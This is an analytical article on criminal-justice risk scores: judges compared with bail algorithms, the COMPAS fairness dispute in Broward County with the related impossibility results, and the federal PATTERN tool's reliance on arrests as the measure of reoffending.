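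The estimate of how many judges did worse than the algorithm relies on a line drawn through only 62 points to predict how jailed people would have behaved if released. Without that line, the share could be anything from 0% to 98%, depending on whether every jailed person would have behaved well or every one badly. But the line doesn't have to go far beyond the data, because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. When Angelova and colleagues extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

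### What set the better judges apart

About 10% of the judges beat the algorithm, and not just by luck. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise.

Angelova and colleagues looked for the reasons by splitting the judges into a "low-skill" group, who each had at least a 90% probability of being worse than the algorithm, and a "high-skill" group of everyone else. The high-skill group was therefore broader than the 10% who beat the algorithm, but its misconduct rate was still on average 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above.

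The two groups of judges overrode the tool about equally often, and for people with similar scores and records. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree didn't predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but that estimate is imprecise.

The difference seems to lie in how judges used facts that the tool left out. Low-skill judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither is strongly related to risk. They were also more likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or whose reports listed aggravating factors, though both predict misconduct. Low-skill judges also set money bail more often, while high-skill judges more often ordered supervision or drug and alcohol treatment. In a survey that 28 of the judges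 answered, the high-skill judges reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, substance abuse and money.

Angelova and colleagues also studied how judges' decisions changed after they heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Such a case provides almost no information about the next defendant. Yet over the following four shifts, low-skill judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rates hardly changed. Across all judges, release rates fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants.

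These results fit Meehl's view of exceptions, since a few judges can tell which unusual facts justify overriding the algorithm and most can't. It is less clear what a court should do about it. The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the successful minority reliably, so a court could not let only those judges override the algorithm. A cap on overrides would restrict both groups about equally. Training judges to use better facts is more appealing, but when Angelova and colleagues added the facts from the reports to a model of the high-skill judges' decisions, the facts explained almost none of those judges' advantage, and nobody yet knows exactly what the better judges are noticing.

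The study supports deferring more to a score even if its base rate is disputed. Comparing judges and the algorithm at the same release rate tests only how well they rank people, and correcting the base rate would not change the algorithm's ranking. A judge who doubts the base rate therefore has little reason to reorder people, though the study can't show how many to release.

### Untrained people and COMPAS

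Perhaps judges could estimate the base rate better than a score does. In a well-known experiment, *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that untrained people were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that many US courts use.

Dartmouth researchers recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Florida, giving the person's sex, age, current charge and earlier offences. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, and learned after each answer whether they were right. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for the COMPAS algorithm. Pooling several people's answers raised their accuracy to 67%, according to the university's own summary, *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Critics of risk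 tools have emphasised this result. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* discusses the argument that if laypeople predict as well as an actuarial tool, courts don't need expert testimony based on one.

But Dressel and Farid also found that a formula using only age and the number of prior convictions was as accurate as COMPAS. So the experiment is evidence for human judgement, but it is equally evidence that COMPAS gained little from its other hundred or so inputs. Bansak (2018) reanalysed the same data in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* and found that statistical models did outperform the participants in important respects.

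Lin and colleagues reran the experiment with 645 people and changed the conditions. Some participants got no feedback, as is normal for judges, who may never hear what happened to the people they released. Some had to predict violent rearrest, which is much rarer than rearrest for any crime. For the Florida defendants, the share of correct predictions was:

| | Any rearrest | Violent rearrest |
|---|---|---|
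| Base rate | 48% | 11% |
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| People with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Predicting that nobody is rearrested | 52% | 89% |

In the first column, people and the tools were nearly tied even without feedback. People did worse than the tools in the second column, where the base rate is low, and in two further datasets with base rates of 29% and 9%. Participants overestimated the risk in all three of these datasets, although Lin and colleagues had repeatedly told them the base rate. Feedback helped a lot, apparently because people learned from it to predict reoffending less often.

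COMPAS doesn't do especially well in the second column either, since it is only as accurate as a rule that clears everyone. Accuracy is a poor guide when an outcome is rare, as with the violence flag in New Mexico, so Lin and colleagues also compared how well people and tools ranked defendants by risk. People did about as well as the tools when only a few facts about each defendant were available, but the tools and models did better when ten more were added, such as employment and drug use. In a group of probationers, 9% of whom were later reincarcerated, the half that participants thought riskiest included 58% of those reincarcerated, compared with 50% for a half picked at random. The figure was 74% for the Level of Service Inventory–Revised, a widely used risk questionnaire, and 80% for a statistical model.

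The participants were not judges, who might do better after years of practice. But Lin and colleagues suspect that real courtrooms are harder, because the extra facts in their experiment were all relevant to risk, while a judge also has to deal with attorneys' statements, victims' accounts and the defendant's demeanour. The experiment still counts against throwing out a score because its base rate is wrong, since people given the correct base rate failed to use it. A judge who relies on instinct instead may well replace one wrong base rate with another that is further off and that no one can check. Correcting the score, or at least telling judges how their own past predictions turned out, looks like a better remedy.

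### What the comparisons assume

All of these studies count a prediction as right if it matches a recorded event, so measurement bias can distort the comparison. A judge who discounts minor arrests in a heavily policed neighbourhood may look less accurate than they are. The New York results are more convincing on this point because they measure missed court dates, which are less prone to this bias. In the mid-Atlantic city, most recorded misconduct was new arrests, but Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates.

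The two bail studies also assume that judges consider only the risk the algorithm predicts. Suppose a judge releases a single parent with a 25% risk and jails someone without children whose risk is 20%. Both studies would treat this as a mistake about risk, even if the judge estimated both risks correctly and released the parent because they thought jail would do more harm to the parent's family. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem.

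The researchers chose bail partly to limit the influence of other motives, since the law in both cities told judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. Kleinberg and colleagues still found gains in New York after allowing for judges who cared about a defendant's job or marriage. Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society and still found that 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The weaker judges were not trading accuracy for racial fairness, because the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have smaller racial disparities.

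So it is hard to attribute the bail results to a difference in values. Values could explain similar results in sentencing, where the law lets a judge consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk. A judge may give a low-risk person a long sentence for a terrible crime without having misjudged the risk, so a score that predicts risk more accurately than the judge is better at only part of the judge's job.

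## COMPAS in Broward County: different base rates and unequal errors

A tool's overall accuracy does not show who bears its mistakes. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time for the defendants from Broward County, Florida, in Dressel and Farid's experiment. But in 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool's mistakes there tended to go in opposite directions for Black and white defendants. This led to what is probably the best-known dispute about risk scores, much of which concerns what happens when two groups have different base rates.

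### What ProPublica found

COMPAS scores people from 1 to 10. Its developer, Northpointe (now equivant), labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Through a public records request, ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial.

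ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the next steps. The reporters matched names and birth dates to criminal records to see who had a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. When they checked 400 cases, about 4% of the matches were wrong. They counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk", because Northpointe's own guide says that supervision agencies take more interest in both than in low scores. The results for Black and white defendants were:

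| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Of these, labelled low risk | 532 (28%) | 461 (48%) |
| No new arrest | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Of these, labelled higher risk | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |

The false positive rate was almost twice as high for Black defendants, and the false negative rate was much higher for white defendants. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, which made these figures famous, compared two defendants. Borden, who is Black, had a high score but no new charges, while Prater, who is white, had a low score but was serving eight years for later breaking into a warehouse.

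Differences in age and criminal record explain some of the gap but not all of it. Chouldechova (2017) reanalysed the data in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* and found that, among people with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

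Chouldechova also shows how unequal error rates can lead to different punishments. Suppose a court jailed everyone with a higher-risk label for 30 days and released everyone else. Among defendants who would not have been arrested again, Black defendants would serve 13.5 days on average and white defendants would serve 7.

### The reply

Northpointe argued that ProPublica had started from the wrong group of people, because a judge sees a label and wants to know how often people with that label reoffend. Among defendants labeled higher-risk in ProPublica's data, the share who reoffended, called the positive predictive value (PPV), was 63% for Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% for white defendants (505 of 854). Northpointe called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" when groups have different distributions of scores.

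Three researchers outside the company reached a similar conclusion. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, compared rearrest rates within each of Northpointe's categories:

| COMPAS category | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

The AUCs were also nearly equal, at 0.70 and 0.69. Once a statistical model included a person's score, age and sex, adding race did not significantly improve its predictions.

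Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also pointed out that Northpointe had developed these scales for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial. That is a fair objection, but it applies at least as much to Broward County's own use of the scales before trial. They also objected to merging the medium and high categories. This matters less than they suggest, because when they counted only "high" scores, the false positive rate fell for both groups, but the rate for Black defendants (14%) was now nearly three times the rate for white defendants (5%).

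ProPublica stood by its findings and quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. The same article confuses these perspectives when it reports that 45% of Black defendants with a higher-risk label were misclassified. The 45% is actually the share of Black defendants without a new arrest who had the label. Among defendants with the label, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest, so by this measure the label was wrong slightly more often for white defendants.

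### Why both sets of figures can be true

Chouldechova showed that a simple equation connects the two findings. Suppose a tool labels some people high risk, and let p be the base rate, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate.

Out of N people, pN have the outcome. The tool labels a share 1 − FNR of them high risk, which makes p(1 − FNR)N correct labels. For each correct label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones, so multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives

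FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000, the tool detects 60% of the people who reoffend, and 60% of its high-risk labels are correct:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
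| Of these, labelled high risk | 300 | 240 |
| People wrongly labelled high risk | 200 | 160 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 27% |

The group with the lower base rate has fewer wrong labels, and more people who don't reoffend to share them.

In the equation, base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants, even if PPV and the detection rate were the same in both groups. The actual ratio in Broward was higher, at 1.9, mainly because COMPAS detected 72% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest and only 52% of the white defendants who did.

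To close the gap in false positive rates, a developer would have to change the false negative rates or the PPVs. Chouldechova calculates that if the PPV were 59% for both groups, lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate would raise their false negative rate from 28% to around 70%. A developer could instead let the PPVs differ, for instance by using a different cut-off for each race. Chouldechova thinks this may be the better approach in some cases, and finds that even a small difference in PPV allows much more similar error rates. But with different cut-offs, two people with the same score could be treated differently because of their race.

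### Scores that are probabilities

Chouldechova's equation applies to yes-or-no labels. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
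- People who don't have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

A short calculation shows why. If a score is calibrated within a group, the group's average score equals its base rate p. Let a be the average score of people who have the outcome, and b the average score of people who don't. Then pa + (1 − p)b = p, which rearranges to

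b / (1 − a) = p / (1 − p)

If a and b are the same in both groups, the left side is too, so the base rates must be equal. The exception is perfect prediction, where a is 1, b is 0, and the left side is undefined.

Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but don't guarantee it. One way to meet them is to give everybody the same score, which would be useless to a judge. Relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much, since Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan also show that a score can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

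The theorem also applies to human estimates of risk. A judge who ignores COMPAS because of its unequal errors will have the same problem if their own estimates are well calibrated.

### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

The mathematical results don't establish whether equal error rates are desirable. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that a perfectly fair score can have unequal error rates. In his thought experiment, each person has a coin with a known bias, and the score is the chance that the coin lands heads. No one could make a better prediction, and people whose coins have the same bias get the same score.

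Suppose room A has 80 people whose coins land heads 70% of the time and 20 people whose coins land heads 20% of the time. Room B has 20 of the first kind and 80 of the second. The score labels anyone whose chance of heads is above 50% "high". On average, 40 people in room A get tails, and 24 of them are labeled high, a false positive rate of 60%. In room B, 70 people get tails and 6 of them are labeled high, a rate of about 9%. Moving people between rooms would change these rates without changing anyone's score or label.

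In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) also rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. He notes that researchers who describe a "fairness tradeoff" between calibration and equal false positive rates assume that both capture something important, an assumption philosophers had not examined. If equal false positive rates have no value in themselves, a calibrated score is no less fair for lacking them.

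Benjamin Eva proposes a different test, base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to match the difference between their base rates. A score that is calibrated within each group always passes, because each group's average score equals its base rate.

ProPublica made a comparison that looks similar, but it used the shares of people above a cut-off rather than average scores. COMPAS labelled 59% of Black defendants higher risk, and 51% had a new arrest. It labelled 35% of white defendants higher risk, and 39% had one. These figures don't establish that the tool exaggerated the difference between the groups, because a perfectly calibrated score can produce the same pattern. The coin score is perfectly calibrated, yet it labels 80% of room A and 20% of room B "high" when the base rates are 60% and 30%.

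The legal scholar Deborah Hellman accepts that predictive value matters for what a judge should believe, but argues that a decision also involves balancing false positives against false negatives. If a tool produces more false positives for each false negative in one group than in another, that suggests the first group's interests may be getting less weight. In Broward County, COMPAS produced about 1.5 false positives for each false negative among Black defendants, and about 0.8 among white defendants. Hellman treats this kind of imbalance as a sign of possible unfairness rather than proof.

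Hedden's coin example also counts against this argument, since room A has six false positives for each false negative and room B has fewer than one. At the cut-off, a calibrated score treats people in both rooms alike. But a person's risk isn't known in the way a coin's bias is. COMPAS's developers chose which facts to use, and those facts may be less informative or less accurate for one group. The example shows that unequal error rates don't prove unfairness, but it doesn't show that COMPAS is fair.

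Calibration doesn't show that either. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen points out that we don't usually think a lack of calibration makes a hiring process unfair, and finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different.

A narrower principle may explain what is troubling about the Broward figures. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues that people should not face uneven risks of misclassification *because of* a protected characteristic such as race, and that equalising those risks may sometimes require using the characteristic explicitly. On this view, whether the gap is unfair depends on how it arose. The error table is not enough to establish that, particularly if policing has distorted the base rates.

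### What a judge should do with the label

When a defendant in Broward County has a higher-risk label, the PPV is the relevant number for a judge estimating that defendant's risk. It was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so the label supports roughly the same estimate for both. The false positive rate alone is of little help, because it describes only people who had no new arrest, and the judge doesn't yet know whether this defendant will be one of them.

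However, both figures are probably too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had applied its two-year cut-off incorrectly. Among people with less than two years of data, it had removed those with no new arrest but kept those with one. Correcting this lowers the overall base rate from 45.1% to 36.2% but hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates.

The mistake changed the mix of people with and without a new arrest but barely changed how either group scored. This is close to a pure case of label shift, so the correction for a new base rate applies. It lowers the overall PPV from 61% to about 52%, which means a higher-risk label would be right only about half the time. This drop matters more to a judge than the four-point difference between the races, but it received much less attention.

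The unequal error rates are more relevant to what the judge does with the estimate. If a higher-risk label leads to jail, the people wrongly given that label are seriously harmed, and in Broward County they were disproportionately Black. A judge could reserve the harshest measures for people in the "high" category. In the data that Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp used, this would lower the false positive rate from 42% to 14% for Black defendants and from 22% to 5% for white defendants, shrinking the absolute gap from 20 percentage points to 9. But the label would then miss 62% of the Black defendants and 80% of the white defendants who were later arrested again.

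The judge could also change what the label leads to. Chouldechova notes that some agencies use high scores to decide who gets help, in which case a high score can be a benefit. If the label led to a place in a good drug treatment programme, the group with more false positives would get more places, and white defendants whom the tool had wrongly labelled low risk might be the ones to complain.

### Using low scores but not high ones

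Kawamleh (2024), in *Algorithmic evidence in U.S criminal sentencing*, makes a bolder proposal. Courts could use low COMPAS scores as a reason for leniency towards Black defendants, but should not use high scores as a reason for harsher treatment of them. The argument is that these scores differ in strength as evidence, which Kawamleh measures by how far a score moves the probability from the group's base rate:

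| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a new arrest before seeing the score | 51% | 39% |
| After a higher-risk label | 63% (up 11 points) | 59% (up 20 points) |
| Chance of no new arrest before seeing the score | 49% | 61% |
| After a low-risk label | 65% (up 17 points) | 71% (up 11 points) |

A low score moves the estimate further than a high one for Black defendants, while a high score moves it further for white defendants. Kawamleh says a court could therefore require equally strong evidence for everyone and still reduce racial disparities, without using a different cut-off for each race.

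The arithmetic is right, but it requires the judge to assume, before knowing anything else about either defendant, that a Black defendant has a 51% chance of a new arrest and a white defendant a 39% chance. Many people would object to that assumption. If the judge instead starts everyone at the overall rate of 45%, the pattern that supported the proposal reverses. A higher-risk label then raises the estimated chance of a new arrest by 18 points for a Black defendant and 14 for a white one, while a low-risk label raises the chance of no new arrest by 10 points for a Black defendant and 16 for a white one.

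Kawamleh could reply by citing the likelihood ratio, which does not depend on the base rate. According to ProPublica, a higher-risk label was 1.61 times as common among Black defendants with a new arrest as among those without one, compared with 2.23 times for white defendants. In this sense, the label is weaker evidence about Black defendants.

But this follows from Chouldechova's equation. The likelihood ratio is (1 − FNR)/FPR, and rearranging the equation gives

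(1 − FNR) / FPR = [PPV / (1 − PPV)] × [(1 − p) / p]

If a label has the same PPV in two groups, it must have a lower likelihood ratio in the group with the higher base rate. The label changes the estimate less in that group because the estimate started closer to its final value. Kawamleh's proposal seems to restate one of the impossibility results and then favor the defendant, although Kawamleh presents it as a way to avoid those results.

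A judge following it might also give a harsher sentence to a white defendant with a 59% risk but not to a Black defendant with a 63% risk. If the harsher sentence is meant to prevent crime, treating the lower risk more severely is hard to justify.

Kawamleh's second test requires a PPV of at least 70% before a high score can count against anyone. This figure comes from Northpointe's rule of thumb that an AUC of 0.70 is satisfactory. AUC measures how well scores rank people, so the rule can't establish what PPV a court should require. The paper suggests that high scores could meet the standard for white defendants but not for Black defendants, but the PPVs it uses are 59% and 63%, both below 70%.

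The result also depends on treating medium scores as high. In Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp's figures, the "high" category alone has a PPV of 75% for Black defendants and 73% for white defendants, so both pass the 70% standard. But if ProPublica's data error inflated these figures as much as it inflated the overall rate, correcting it would bring both below 70% again. The standard can therefore permit or forbid the use of high scores for everyone, depending on the cut-off and the base rate, and none of these versions separates the races as Kawamleh intended.

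Part of the proposal still holds, because Kawamleh's argument that courts should require stronger evidence to harm someone than to show leniency doesn't depend on race or on any particular base rate. A court could treat low scores as a reason for leniency for all defendants and be much more reluctant to use high scores against any of them. This rule would probably still reduce the harm from higher-risk labels to Black defendants, who receive more of them.

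### Who sets the cut-off

In a more recent reanalysis, *Code is law*, Engel, Linhardt and Schubert (2024) argue that the problem affects all defendants. They tested different cut-offs on 1,440 people from the ProPublica data. If a judge jailed everyone with a score of 4 or more, the judge would jail 577 people who would not have reoffended and release only 73 who would. With a cut-off of 7, the numbers would be 239 and 275. The most accurate cut-off was 9, near the top of the scale.

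Engel and colleagues conclude that COMPAS is biased against defendants in general, because its labels encourage judges to jail people at scores well below 9. The first comparison somewhat overstates this, because they describe a cut-off of 4 as "medium risk". Northpointe counts a 4 as low, so a judge who followed the labels would wrongly jail fewer than 577 people. Accuracy is also a questionable standard, since it treats a needless detention and a missed offence as equally bad. They acknowledge that a legislature might reasonably weigh the two differently, but object that none has done so, and that a private company's labels influence the choice without indicating how many mistakes of each kind judges should expect.

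Northpointe's manual leaves it to users to decide what level of risk is a problem. A county could use these figures to start making that decision openly. Lowering the cut-off from 7 to 4 would jail 338 more people who would not reoffend and 202 more who would. That is worthwhile only if releasing one person who reoffends is at least 1.7 times as bad as jailing one who would not. Chouldechova cites estimates of that ratio from 2.6 to more than 15, which would favour the lower cut-off. Respondents to Stevenson and Mayson's survey thought a month in jail was as bad as being assaulted, so they would probably favour the higher one.

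## The federal PATTERN tool: arrest as the measure of reoffending

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which of COMPAS's errors mattered, but both counted a new arrest as reoffending. The US government does the same in PATTERN, the tool it uses on people in federal prison. Both tools are open to measurement bias, because arrests depend on the police as well as on the person arrested.

### How PATTERN works

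The First Step Act of 2018 required the Justice Department to rate every federal prisoner's risk of reoffending as minimum, low, medium or high. The Federal Bureau of Prisons has done this since January 2020 with PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. Men and women have separate scales, and each person gets one score for general recidivism and one for violent recidivism.

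"General recidivism" means any new arrest within three years of release, excluding traffic offences other than drink-driving, or any return to federal prison. "Violent recidivism" means a new arrest for homicide, sexual assault, robbery, assault, a weapons offence or another violent crime. *Federal Prisons* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), counts 15 factors in the tool and classes 11 as changeable, including education, misconduct in prison and completed programmes. The Justice Department's 2025 list of AI systems describes PATTERN as "agentic AI", according to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*, but the published scoring guide is a table of points that anyone can add up.

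For example, a 35-year-old man has a high school diploma, no history of violence, no misconduct in prison and an untreated drug problem. On the men's general scale he gets 21 points for his age and 24 for a fairly long criminal record, and loses 2 for the diploma. His total of 43 is in the medium range (40 to 54). Completing two courses would take off 6 points and turning 41 would take off 7, so either would move him to low. His 19 points on the violence scale put him in the low category there. The Bureau uses the higher of the two categories, so it treats him as medium risk.

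The category matters because of time credits, which let prisoners move early to a halfway house, home confinement or supervised release. An eligible prisoner earns 10 days of credit for every 30 days, or 15 if they are minimum or low risk and their risk has not risen over two assessments. That adds up to about 120 or 180 days of credit a year.

The risk category has a larger effect on whether prisoners can use the credits. A prisoner ordinarily needs a minimum or low rating at the last two assessments to move to a halfway house or home confinement, but only at the last one to move to supervised release. Anyone rated medium or high has to petition the warden, so the category works as a presumption that the warden can override. Some offences, including many violent and sexual ones, make a prisoner ineligible whatever their score.

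### Errors in the scoring

The Act requires an annual review of the tool, and an early one found serious mistakes. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), the developers had counted joining a programme as completing it, and each day of work in the prison industries as a separate work programme. Correcting the data changed the weights for 37 of 60 possible answers. When the reviewers applied a provisional corrected version to everyone in custody in November 2020, about 11% of men and 10% of women changed risk category. More than 4% of each group crossed the cutoff between low and medium risk.

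Staff were also filling in the form by hand, and for over 20% of prisoners the category they recorded differed from the one a computer produced from Bureau records. The Bureau automated the scoring in August 2021 and adopted PATTERN 1.3, a version with new weights, the following spring.

### What the latest review found

The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) tested PATTERN version 1.3 on 40,293 people who left prison in the year to September 2019. Three-year AUCs ranged from 0.745 to 0.776, at or above the top of the range that Fazel and colleagues found for sentencing tools. The general scale was somewhat more accurate at ranking risk among white men (0.799) than among Black men (0.753).

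All of these people left prison before the Federal Bureau of Prisons began using PATTERN, so the reviewers had to calculate their scores afterwards. The next review was due to cover the first people with a PATTERN score at release. In January 2026, however, the latest review on the Bureau's official list, *AG Reports on FSA*, was still the one from August 2024.

The reviewers also checked whether people of different races with the same score had the same rate of recorded reoffending. On the general scale, the rate was 6.6 percentage points lower for Black men than for white men, 4.3 points lower for Hispanic men and 9.3 points lower for Asian men, so the score overpredicted risk for all three groups relative to white men. It underpredicted risk for Native American men, whose rate was 12.5 points higher. Compared with white women, the rate was 7.9 points lower for Black women, 4.4 points lower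 for Hispanic women and 11.1 points higher for Native American women.

The result for Black men reversed for violence. They were 4.9 percentage points more likely than white men with the same score to have a new violent arrest.

The review's counts also give the share of men in each general category who had a new arrest or returned to federal prison within three years:

| Category | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Native American |
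|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 32% | 30% | 31% | 20% | 56% |
| Medium | 63% | 55% | 58% | 53% | 78% |
| High | 80% | 76% | 76% | 80% | 87% |

Native American men in the low-risk category had about the same recorded reoffending rate as Black men in the medium-risk category, but of these two groups, normally only the men in the low-risk category can use credits.

The overprediction for Black men is also growing. The reviewers found no significant difference among men released in 2014 and 2015, but an overprediction of 2 points for 2016, 3 for 2017 and more than 6 for 2019. They suggest that changes in arrest rates over time may have contributed. The tool's weights come from people released between 2009 and 2013, so it may be getting out of date.

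### Moving the cut points

In April 2022 the attorney general raised the cut points on the general scales, partly to reduce racial disparities and partly to let more people use their credits. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022) estimated the effect on men from past releases:

| Share of men rated minimum or low | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All men | 44% | 55% |
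| White | 56% | 65% |
| Black | 32% | 43% |
| Hispanic | 51% | 64% |
| Asian | 70% | 79% |
| Native American | 22% | 34% |

White men had been 1.76 times as likely as Black men to get one of the two lower ratings, and the change reduced that to 1.51. The Department reported the new ratio as 1.42, which does not match its own percentages. The gap fell only from 24 to 22 percentage points. Among women, the share with one of these ratings rose from 78% to 83%.

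Without changing anyone's estimated risk, the Department decided that a group of men with a 33% rate of recorded reoffending could count as "low", and published the rate. This is a more open way to choose a threshold than relying on a vendor's labels, as Broward County did. The Department left the violence cut points alone, so the violence scale still limits who can leave early. In that scale's two lower categories, 6.9% of men had a violent arrest within three years. But moving a cut point can't fix a score that means different things for different groups, because Black men and white men just above the line will have different rates of new arrests wherever it is set.

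### How a score can be right about arrests and wrong about offending

All of these comparisons use recorded events. To see what that can hide, suppose two groups reoffend equally often, but police catch more of the offenders in one of them. Assume also that police arrest only people who have reoffended.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People released | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 400 | 400 |
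| Chance that police arrest a reoffender | 50% | 35% |
| People with a new arrest | 200 | 140 |
| Recorded base rate | 20% | 14% |

The developer sees only the last two rows. If any factor, such as neighbourhood or number of past arrests, helps to tell the groups apart, a score that fits the data well will average about 20% in group A and 14% in group B. It will be calibrated for arrests in both groups but will show a difference in offending that does not exist.

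The score can also rank individuals in the wrong order. A man in group A with a 40% chance of reoffending has a 20% chance of arrest, while a man in group B with a 50% chance of reoffending has a 17.5% chance. If the threshold is 18%, a court will restrict the first man but not the second, although the second is more likely to reoffend.

Recalibration won't help, because both scores already match the arrest rates. A high AUC won't reveal the problem either, because the score correctly ranks the two men by their chance of arrest. Dividing each score by the chance that a reoffender in that man's group is arrested would recover the true reoffending rates (0.20/0.50 is 40% and 0.175/0.35 is 50%), but police records don't show those chances because they omit reoffenders who were never caught.

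Measurement bias can also mislead someone testing a score for racial bias. Suppose a different score gave everyone in both groups 17%, which would be fair if the groups offended equally. A reviewer who checked it against arrests would conclude that it underpredicted for group A and overpredicted for group B. Adjusting the score to match arrests would then give group A higher scores than group B, even though the two groups offend equally.

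If police arrest Black men more readily than white men for the same conduct, PATTERN's general scale would overpredict Black men's actual offending by more than 6.6 points. Such bias should give Black men more new arrests than white men with the same true risk, yet they have fewer than white men with the same score. The violence result is harder to interpret, because the extra 4.9 points could reflect more violence or a greater likelihood of arrest for the same conduct.

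Bias in the factors could explain why a score fitted to arrests still overpredicts arrests for Black men. In the latest review, 24% of Black men and 18% of white men were in the category for the longest criminal records, which adds 40 points on the general scale. About 46% of Black men and 36% of white men had at least one misconduct report in prison, and those reports depend partly on what staff choose to write up. If Black men get longer records for the same behaviour, their records will exaggerate their risk. This is plausible, but the review isn't enough to distinguish it from other explanations.

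### How much of the arrest gap comes from policing

How well arrests measure reoffending varies greatly by crime. Drug possession usually has no victim who calls the police, so arrests depend on where officers look and whom they search. The American Civil Liberties Union's *A Tale of Two Countries* (2020) found that police were 3.6 times as likely to arrest a Black person as a white person for marijuana possession, although the two groups used it at similar rates.

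For violent crime, researchers can compare arrests with victims' accounts. Allen Beck of the Bureau of Justice Statistics did this for 2018, using a national survey that asks people about crimes against them, whether or not they told the police. Black people were 13% of the population, 29% of violent offenders by victims' accounts, and 33% of people arrested for nonfatal violent crimes. For the more serious of these crimes, Beck found that police arrested Black and white people roughly in proportion to their offending. The survey can't cover homicide, and victims may misjudge an offender's race, but the comparison gives little support to the idea that police bias in making arrests explains most of the racial gap in arrests for serious violence.

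Some studies find a gap in the other direction. D'Alessio and Stolzenberg (2003) studied violent crimes known to police in 17 states and found that the odds of arrest were higher for white offenders than for Black offenders, by 22% for robbery and 13% for aggravated assault. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato and colleagues (2021) used later data from 16 states and found that the size and direction of the racial gap varied with the details of the crime, and that arrest rates differed greatly from place to place. Given this variation, a single national correction for biased arrests would probably be wrong almost everywhere.

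Using arrest to measure reoffending is a bigger problem for PATTERN's general scale than for its violence scale. Among men in the latest review, 47% had some recorded reoffence but only 19% had a violent arrest, so about three in five of those counted as reoffending had no new arrest for violence. The violence scale still includes weapons offences, though. Police often discover an illegal gun by stopping and searching someone, so these arrests share some of the problems of drug arrests and can't be checked against a survey of victims.

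Since 2023, the Bureau has been working with the University of California, Berkeley on measuring reoffending by reconviction instead of arrest. This would exclude arrests where prosecutors drop the case for lack of evidence. It would still miss offences that police never detect, and it would still count marijuana possession when it leads to a conviction. GAO reports that it is too soon to know whether the Bureau can collect the data.

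### How much bias would change the conclusion

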